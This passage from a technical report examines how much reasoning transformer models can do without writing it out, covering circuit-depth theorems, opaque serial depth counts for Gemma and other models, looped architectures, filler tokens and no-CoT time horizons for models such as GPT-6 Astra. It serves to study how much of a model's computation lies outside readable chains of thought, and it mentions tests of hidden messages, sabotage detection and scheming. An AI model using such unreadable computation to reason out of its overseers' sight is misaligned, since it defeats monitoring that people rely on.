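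The most enthusiastic case for attention comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose post on how information flows through transformers was summarised in one of the documents that the introspection researchers put in their prompts, according to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. Janus counts routes. If information has to move up $n$ layers and along $m$ positions, one at a time and in any order, the number of possible paths is

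$$\binom{m+n}{n}.$$

There are about $10^{50}$ paths from layer 1 to layer 26 across a thousand positions. Janus infers that a model can in principle draw on a rich record of its earlier internal states, and the injection experiment supports this inference.

But each of those paths goes up through the same 25 layers and never returns to an earlier one. More paths give the model more ways to combine earlier results, but no more layers to process them in. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* likewise argues that data gets no more steps of processing than the network has layers, whichever path it takes, unless the model writes a meaningful token.

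An experiment with very small models suggests that what a transformer does with its cache can matter more than how much the cache holds. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, also describe a bottleneck, but theirs is the cache together with the last hidden state, through which everything the past text contributes to later output must pass. They argue that this bottleneck keeps too much, because training encourages the model to preserve its input in detail when an abstract summary might be more useful for reasoning.

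In one experiment, a module rewrote a transformer's whole cache every 16 tokens without enlarging it. On multiplication of numbers with up to eight digits, ordinary transformers with 4, 8 and 16 million parameters all got about 80 per cent right. A 4-million-parameter transformer with a 2.8-million-parameter rewriting module got 98 per cent. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, it got 19 per cent, and the best ordinary model got 6. The improvement did not require a larger cache, but the module adds computation as well as reorganising what the cache holds, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

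The argument's first premise still holds despite the objection, because it concerned only the return of information to the bottom of the network. The second premise needs correcting, because a standard transformer passes a large amount of information from each position to later ones without writing it as tokens, though only into higher layers. To get a result back to the layer that produced it, or to any layer below, the model has to write it as tokens, each of which carries fewer than twenty bits.

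## How many dependent steps fit into one forward pass

The cache passes results only to higher layers, so a chain of steps that the model doesn't write out ends at the top layer, however long the text is. Premise 3 is a claim about how much work fits within those layers. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and hardware a problem needs, measures this as circuit depth.

### Depth and size

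A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates. Each gate takes inputs from earlier gates, and no path loops back. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate has its own processor, each gate can run as soon as its inputs are ready, so the depth is also the time the circuit needs.

Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but many of them can be done at the same time. A circuit can add the numbers in 512 pairs, then add the results in 256 pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. No one knows of a similar shortcut for repeated squaring, which squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and does the same to the remainder, for example a thousand times. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitably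 chosen divisors, no realistic number of parallel processors can make the computation much faster. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated squaring as one of its test cases.

A transformer is built for parallel work like the addition. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer text makes the computation much bigger but hardly any deeper. A forward pass of gpt-oss-120b goes through 36 layers whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue that this lack of depth is a tradeoff for fast training. They speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

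### What a fixed depth rules out

The theorems sort problems into classes by how the circuits that solve them must grow with the input length $n$, and three of these classes are enough here.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve at every input length, using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only as a power of $n$.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count.
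- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.

Each class contains the one above it. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰, and several results below rely on this assumption.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing anything first can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume a fixed number of layers and, for an input of $n$ tokens, about $\log n$ bits of precision in the network's numbers, just enough to record a position in the text. Li and colleagues modelled real hardware more closely, with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every operation, and got a tighter limit, AC⁰, so on long enough inputs their transformers can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026), a survey, reports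 that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC⁰.

If the usual conjectures hold, these limits rule out solving systems of linear equations, several kinds of logical deduction, and planning in general. But the theorems are about exact solutions for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may still solve such problems easily when the input is short, though no specific length follows from the theorems.

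### What each written token adds

The limit changes once the model can write tokens. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention looks up the two earlier values the gate needs, and the feed-forward part combines them. The resulting token is fed back in at the first layer, so the next gate can use the model's full depth again.

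Each of these tokens is a 0 or a 1, so passing one bit per step is enough for a computation $T$ steps deep, as long as the layers can attend to the earlier bits.

There is a catch in the construction, which stores the layout of the circuit in the model's position embeddings and may use different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use a single transformer for all lengths and compare it with a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ be the problems that such a machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ those that a transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. Then

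$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2 + n^2\right),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The left-hand side means that one written token buys at least one step of the machine. It requires some idealisation: each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the best matches and gives the rest nothing, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state instead of all of it. A transformer that can write a number of tokens proportional to $n$ can then follow any process with a fixed number of states. If the number of tokens may be any power of $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

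A very short chain adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any reasoning problem for which about $\log n$ written steps would help, and Li and colleagues show why. Ten one-bit tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a shallow circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. A thousand such tokens can form about $10^{301}$ chains, which is too many to try. The method works for short chains only because they carry so few bits, so bandwidth has some bearing on serial depth.

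More writing also keeps helping. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget $r(n)$ of at least $n$ steps, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}\left(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\right).$$

For example, some problems are solvable with about $n^{1.01}$ written steps but not with about $n$. The proof needs no unproved conjecture. It uses the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Combining that theorem with the earlier comparisons between transformers and Turing machines would only have separated $r(n)$ steps from $r(n)^9$. Le and colleagues closed most of the gap by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input length.

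All of these are proofs that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate matter.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and last cups | EBCDA |
| Move the first cup to the end | BCDAE |
| Swap the second and third cups | BDCAE |

The list may have thousands of lines, but anyone following it has to remember only the current order. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ possible orders, and

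$$\log_2 120 \approx 6.9 \text{ bits}.$$

A vocabulary with one entry for each order would therefore be enough, and a Gemma token can hold more than twice the bits needed. A model that writes one token per instruction could follow a list of any length that fits in its context.

A transformer of fixed depth cannot do the same task without writing anything down once the list is long enough, assuming that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Four cups would be easier, because their possible rearrangements have a structure that shallow circuits can exploit.

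The size of the running state has little effect on how many steps fit into one forward pass. If each instruction moved the hand of a seven-hour clock forward, the running state would be about 2.8 bits. But the order of the moves wouldn't matter, so a model could add them all at once and take the remainder after dividing by seven.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both kinds of task. For permutations of five numbers, accuracy without a chain of thought mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Models that wrote the running order after each permutation did well, even with few layers. A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from in training, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the running orders without feeding them back in as tokens. Those models did worse than the ones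 that used a chain of thought, both here and on repeated squaring. On the clock task, models with few layers handled reasonably long inputs without a chain of thought.

Tracking the cups is less serial than it looks, though, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. A circuit can therefore combine 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and finish in ten rounds, just as with addition. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can do this if their depth grows in proportion to $\log n$. The result covers every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input once. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. Every four additional layers double the length, so the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b would be enough for about 215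 symbols.

Without this method, a model would run out of layers much sooner. When a transformer updates a running state one step at a time, each new state depends on the previous one, so it has to sit in a higher layer (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*). If gpt-oss-120b worked out the order of the cups after the first instruction in layer 5 and used one more layer for each later instruction, it would reach its top layer after 32 instructions. Mozer and colleagues object that the logarithmic result shows only that a solution can be constructed, not that a model can learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal's training experiments provide some evidence that models can, since the depth they needed closely matched the theory.

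The method in rounds also needs bandwidth. The first round on 1,024 instructions produces 512 intermediate results, about 3,500 bits in total. The hidden states at 512 positions can hold these results and pass them to the next layers, but a model that wrote them out would need 512 tokens. This is why, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved, a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for such problems but the same number of written tokens isn't.

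So a model can perform many serial steps by writing tokens that each carry little information, but it completes only one step per token. For the cups, a deeper network is faster. Repeated squaring is better suited to writing out intermediate results, because no known method does it in a few rounds and each step passes very little information to the next. In Li and colleagues' version, every remainder is below 1,000 and fits in a ten-bit token, and a single-layer transformer could in principle do the task perfectly by writing the remainders down.

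### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, so they don't give the number of dependent steps for a particular model. Counting the model's layers is an unreliable substitute because it isn't obvious what should count as a layer. Attention, for instance, does more successive operations than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead base their measure on circuit depth, which depends only on the function the network computes.

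They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, provided the function consists of smooth pieces. Either kind adds one to the depth. For a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters,

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \, \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in $S$, and $P$ is any path through it. Without the restriction on size, an enormous table of answers for every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute almost anything.

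Calculating opaque serial depth requires marking the readable points in the computation, such as the tokens of an ordinary language model. The calculation works backwards from each readable point, adding each operation's depth to that of its deepest input, and stops at other readable points. The largest total is the opaque serial depth. An operation on $n$ numbers, such as a sum, has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because a circuit can combine the numbers in pairs.

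We can count dependent steps in a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. After each hidden layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds them up in two rounds (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
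- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, every sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25. Making the layers 256 times as wide would less than triple the network's depth.

For Gemma 3 1B, looking up and scaling a token's embedding counts as 19. Each of the 22 layers with a short attention window adds 169. The depth of the four global layers depends on the length of the text, and at the maximum of 32,768 tokens each adds 181. A final normalisation and the output table add 17 and 12:

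$$19 + 22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 17 + 12 = 4{,}490.$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to this. The larger Gemma models come out as follows.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Most of the 4,490 dependent steps come from adding up long lists of products and normalising vectors, at about 170 to 190 steps per layer, so the total is not a count of reasoning steps. In the construction for the cups, Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers would be enough for about five rounds of pairing.

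These figures are upper bounds for two reasons. First, the definition is based on the shallowest possible circuit, which is practically impossible to find. Any circuit that computes the right function gives a valid bound, so the researchers used the network's own operations, though a cleverer circuit might be shallower. They also published a program that calculates the bound automatically, but its results are about 28 per cent higher than theirs (5,728 for the 1B model) because it misses some simplifications. Second, the count covers what the architecture allows with any weights, and a trained model may use far less of it. Experiments are needed to measure how much models actually work out without text.

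The program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model designed like gpt-oss-120b, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar amount of computation per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower. But much of the difference must come from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model had 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

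The measure is most useful for comparing architectures. In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the hidden state, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. $O(\cdot)$ means that, up to a constant factor, the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Where an unreadable path can go |
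|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ | Up, and one step along for each token |
| Continuous thoughts | $O(L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ | Up, then back to the bottom at every reasoning step |
| Opaque memory kept between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Through any number of earlier queries |

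Here, "recurrent network" means one that passes a vector from each token to the next within a layer. Continuous thoughts feed latent states back into the model without turning them into tokens, and their formula assumes that nobody can read the hidden states. In the last row, a model reads a memory that people can't read, works on it and writes it back, so each stored item can build on any amount of earlier hidden work.

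The differences between the rows formalize the argument about the token bottleneck. In the transformer, length appears only inside a logarithm. With continuous thoughts, the number of reasoning steps multiplies everything else.

### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable, and that choice changes the result completely. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Sheffield and colleagues' proposal, wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model. Under this rule, a point is readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that early training. The developer must not have changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, and training must not send error signals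 back through the tokens to adjust weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break the rule for natural-language-rooted-node-separated depth (NLS depth), even if it garbles the chain of thought. This is deliberate, because nobody can know in advance how garbled the text will become. NLS depth therefore distinguishes between architectures but doesn't detect a loss of readability within one, which has separate causes.

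Redwood Research also uses a different definition of a gate, which can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and allows a circuit up to $10^{26}$ gates. These rules reduce the number of dependent steps. Two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, successive operations on the same pair of numbers merge into one gate, and much of the normalisation can run in parallel with other work.

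In a short-window layer of Gemma 3 1B, the attention part then comes to 45:

- 10 to compute the queries, keys and values
- 9 to compare queries with keys
- 2 to scale the results and take exponentials
- 10 to add up the weighted values over 512 tokens
- 1 to divide by the total weight
- 10 to combine the results of the different heads
- 3 to normalise the result and add it to the hidden state

The feed-forward part adds 28, for a total of 73 per layer. A global layer comes to 79, and choosing the output token costs 32, so the whole model has a depth of

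$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

This is less than half of Google DeepMind's figure of 4,490 for the same network. A depth figure means little unless readers know how it was counted. For models with secret architectures, Redwood Research would like companies to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both counted the same way.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, there is a rule of thumb:

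$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

It gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, which is very close to the detailed count. It gives just under 3,000 for gpt-oss-120b with a context of 131,072 tokens.

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models it has been roughly proportional to the fourth root of the number of active parameters, meaning those that a model uses for each token, so a model needs about sixteen times as many to become twice as deep. If training compute continues to grow fivefold a year and developers put it into parameters and data in the usual proportions, depth should increase by a factor of about

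$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

each year and double every three to four years.

### Looped transformers

Looping can add depth much faster than that. Raschka, who writes about machine-learning architectures, gives two open models as examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B passes the hidden states through its 22 layers twice before producing a token, for a total of 44 layers of computation. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B passes them through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. The extra passes add no weights, but they take as much computation as extra layers would, and each pass needs its own entries in the key-value cache.

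If the whole network runs $k$ times for each token, its opaque serial depth is $k$ times as large. Redwood Research points out that a 60-layer stack used twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. The concern is that a developer can easily increase the depth further by running the stack more times.

In Geiping and colleagues' 2025 recurrent-depth model, whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops. According to Raschka, the model loops through four shared layers between two initial and two final ones. With 64 loops, a forward pass runs through 260 layers using the weights of only eight. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, but scores on mathematics and programming problems continued to improve with more.

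Most looped models have so far made only a few passes because each one adds computation. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation. Still, *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, estimates that running the middle half of a network twice reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by 7 to 18 per cent.

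Even with many loops, a transformer can't update a running state indefinitely. Mozer and colleagues note that each update still moves the state up the stack of layers. Looping makes the stack taller, but the state eventually reaches the top, and the model then has to output it as tokens. Looping lets a model do more between one token and the next, but long enough problems still require a chain of thought.

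OpenAI has given an assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, and Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. At the usual rate of growth in depth, even a doubling would have taken three to four years.

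### Two models that strain the measure

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a much higher NLS depth than similar models, and the reason is almost trivial. In each of its 61 layers it twice runs the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which rescales a small table of numbers again and again until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds about 100 to the depth:

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200.$$

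But each run works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any significant hidden reasoning. Redwood Research treats this as a flaw in its definition. Leaving the runs out shortens the longest path by 25 per cent, presumably because another long path then becomes the longest. One possible fix is to use gates with more input bits, so that an entire run counts as a single gate. Another is to weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

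Many layers of Kimi-K3, another open model, use a form of attention that carries a summary forward from each token to the next, much like a recurrent network. If depth were counted in the order the software normally runs these layers, it would grow with the length of the text. However, depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, and the update these layers use has a parallel form that is far shallower. Kimi-K3 is therefore only moderately deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Redwood Research considers the added depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth added by stacking ordinary layers.

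In both cases the factor is fairly small compared with the change the measure is meant to detect. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states that nobody could read, its NLS depth would rise from 1,954 to nearly two million, more than a hundred times the figure for the deepest open model that reasons in text.

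## How much models work out without writing

To measure how much a trained model works out unseen, researchers stop it from writing and see which questions it still gets right.

In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...*, Greenblatt describes a typical set-up from Redwood Research. The prompt gives ten example problems with bare answers, then a new problem and an instruction to reply with a number and no explanation. Where the developer allows it, Greenblatt also starts the model's reply with "Answer:", which makes the model very likely to write the number next. On 907 mostly easy competition problems in mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right.

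Researchers often convert such scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. They estimate how long each task would take a person, then fit a curve such as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The human times are often estimates. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 guess how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME.

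*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould and colleagues, applied this method to tasks covering mathematics, science, puzzles, programming, hidden messages and the detection of sabotage. A follow-up by the same team, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, describes the suite as 31 benchmarks with short answers and six that require longer output, such as a program. On the short-answer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. Using data on models released between 2019 and April 2026, the team made a median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

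### The estimate for Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the team ran its suite on it four days later. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the average score rose by 19.5 percentage points, though the gains were uneven.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (% right) | Astra (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from example grids) | 28 | 92 |
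| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| KenKen (arithmetic number grids) | 3 | 15 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra's horizon was hard to estimate because it scored at least 98 per cent on ten benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls. Fitting the curve to the short-answer results gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with $k = 0.276$. That curve is so flat that it implies a 27 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person 96 hours.

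The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to an hour, and $k$ rose to 0.554. Even on this steeper curve, a task has to be about a twelfth of the horizon, or roughly a minute and a half, for Astra to get it right 80 per cent of the time.

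One reader objected that the fitted curve contradicts the assumption of zero success. The team replied that the curve is uninformative once a model has solved nearly everything, and that Astra does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as Sudoku. That makes zero a reasonable guess for very long tasks, but the result still depends on how many imaginary benchmarks of such tasks the team includes. With one instead of ten, the middle estimate is more than an hour, and with twenty it is between 13 and 28 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly vary gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate because it excludes tasks that were easy for Astra. Overall, the team roughly estimates that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

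OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a separate measurement by the UK AI Security Institute, on competition mathematics alone. The institute put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It had limited time for testing and warned that Astra's training data might have included some of the problems, which would inflate the figure.

Astra's range overlaps with the very wide interval for GPT-5.5, and the team gave Astra a special prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, so the size of the jump is uncertain from the horizons alone. The individual scores are better evidence that it was large, since a prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 28 to 92 per cent. Even the bottom of Astra's range is above the 7 minutes the team had forecast for 2028.

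### Why meaningless tokens can help

Putting meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer gives a model more computation without letting it reason in words. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than without them. It left open whether larger models would benefit.

Several newer models solve more problems without written reasoning when the prompt includes filler text or repeats the problem. When Greenblatt had the prompt count from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Stating the problem five times had the same effect. On randomly generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised the score from 47 to 59 per cent. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers on the competition problems, though very long filler often made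 results worse. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to improve measurably. For models that benefit from repeated problems, Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

Astra gained more from filler than Opus 4.5 had. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics from 77 to nearly 90 per cent. The main estimate of its horizon was made without filler, so it may be too low.

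Filler works because the model runs every token through its layers, whatever the token is. At each filler position, the model can attend to the question and store part of the calculation, which the position that produces the answer can read from the cache. Suppose a question asks whether any three of 30 numbers add up to zero. For each of the 435 pairs, the model has to check whether the list also contains a third number that brings the sum to zero. With 435 filler tokens, it could check one pair at each position, all in the same few layers.

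Filler tokens make the network wider but no deeper, because the tester chooses them in advance and they carry nothing from the top layers back to the bottom. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether a model that wrote unlimited filler itself could do many steps of serial thinking. It could only if it varied the filler to record its results, and then the tokens would have meaning.

*Reading Between the Dots* found no gain when filler came before the question, where its positions can't attend to the question. After the question, 50 counting tokens raised the open model Kimi K2's score from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent on sums of two recalled facts, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. This dependence on position is evidence against the possibility that extra text simply changes how the model treats the prompt. That explanation also doesn't easily account for the successful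 swapping of cached answers between problems.

Still, filler sometimes changes a model's behaviour. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested one of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models on three artificial tasks. Every kind of filler helped it count variables, and none helped on arithmetic, where it got almost nothing right. On multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy from about 90 per cent to almost zero. With those lists, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Astra also lost up to 14 points on one numerical test of strategic scheming when given filler.

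Researchers disagree about which models benefit. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that models acquire the ability during pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text, and that smaller models gain more. Greenblatt found the reverse, that weaker models gain little or nothing. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly on Greenblatt's arithmetic but did improve on sums of recalled facts in the other study, so the difference in tasks probably explains some of the disagreement.

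### Questions with dependent steps

Questions that chain recalled facts test serial depth more directly than arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel. Each look-up in the chain needs the result of the one before. For example, a question might ask for the flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

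Models can sometimes answer multi-step questions without going through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may have appeared near "United States" so often in training that a model can answer without working out the year. They therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

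In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) ruled out shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Both tasks take two steps, so the failure with two invented facts doesn't show that the network has too few layers. Success also depends on how the model learned the facts.

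Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning...*, went back to real facts but combined unrelated ones, as in the question about Pushkin. Each type of question had enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of three-step questions. Two newer models did better, especially with filler that counted to 300.

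| Model | Two steps (%) | Two steps with filler (%) | Three steps (%) | Three steps with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

On four steps, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance.

Models recall facts more easily in parallel than in sequence, as another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 86 per cent right with the question stated five times. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it got 7 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, given filler in both cases, fell from 89 to 36 per cent. The extra look-up is easy by itself, but the model can't start it until it has the sum.

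Models seem to struggle to recall facts from their weights one after another. When Greenblatt put a table of the facts for each step in the prompt, and repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions correctly every time and four-step questions more than 75 per cent of the time. The model only needs attention to find a fact in the prompt. But a fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers, and if the model finishes the first look-up above the layers that hold the second fact, it can't go back to them.

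Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, but even a chain of ten doesn't have to take ten successive steps. If the whole table is in the prompt, a model can combine the look-ups in pairs, as with the cups, and reach the end of the chain in four rounds.

It is less clear why filler helps with chains of recalled facts, whose steps can't run in parallel in any obvious way. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that the model makes many unreliable attempts at once and takes the most common answer. The model might instead look up several candidates for a later step in advance, such as the flowers of many states, and pick one once an earlier step produces the state's number. Greenblatt's scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

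### Minutes are not steps

Opus 4.5 solved about half the competition problems that it rated at three to four minutes of a strong student's time, with each problem stated five times. One asked in how many ways the police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is

$$7 \times 5 \times 3 = 105.$$

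A student may spend most of those minutes finding the method, whereas a model that recognises the type of problem has only two multiplications left to do.

Memory can save even more steps. Greenblatt could not use past AIME problems because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent of the well-known competition problems right without reasoning. It did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it remembered the answers, since a model working them out should have done worse on the hard ones.

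Recall and parallel work can replace serial steps, so a horizon eight times as long doesn't require a network eight times as deep. In the cup construction, for example, twelve extra layers would be enough for a list eight times as long. Astra's reported looping may have added some depth, and better training may have taught the model to use its layers more efficiently. Redwood Research recommends tracking no-CoT ability as well as depth.

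A horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR (2026), the research organisation that introduced the measure, found that updating its task collection slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. For Astra, the usable estimates on single benchmarks range from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions. Their median is only two or three minutes, though that excludes the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved. A horizon of half an hour therefore doesn't mean Astra can do half of all half-hour tasks without writing.

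A badly chosen prompt can make any of these figures too low. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 got 65 per cent of the sums of recalled facts right, and stating the question five times raised that to 85 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to get it to answer immediately through the prompt and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, which may have lowered its scores. There is also a small chance that the service left some of the model's reasoning out of its replies, which would have raised them.

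### Hard tasks and long ones

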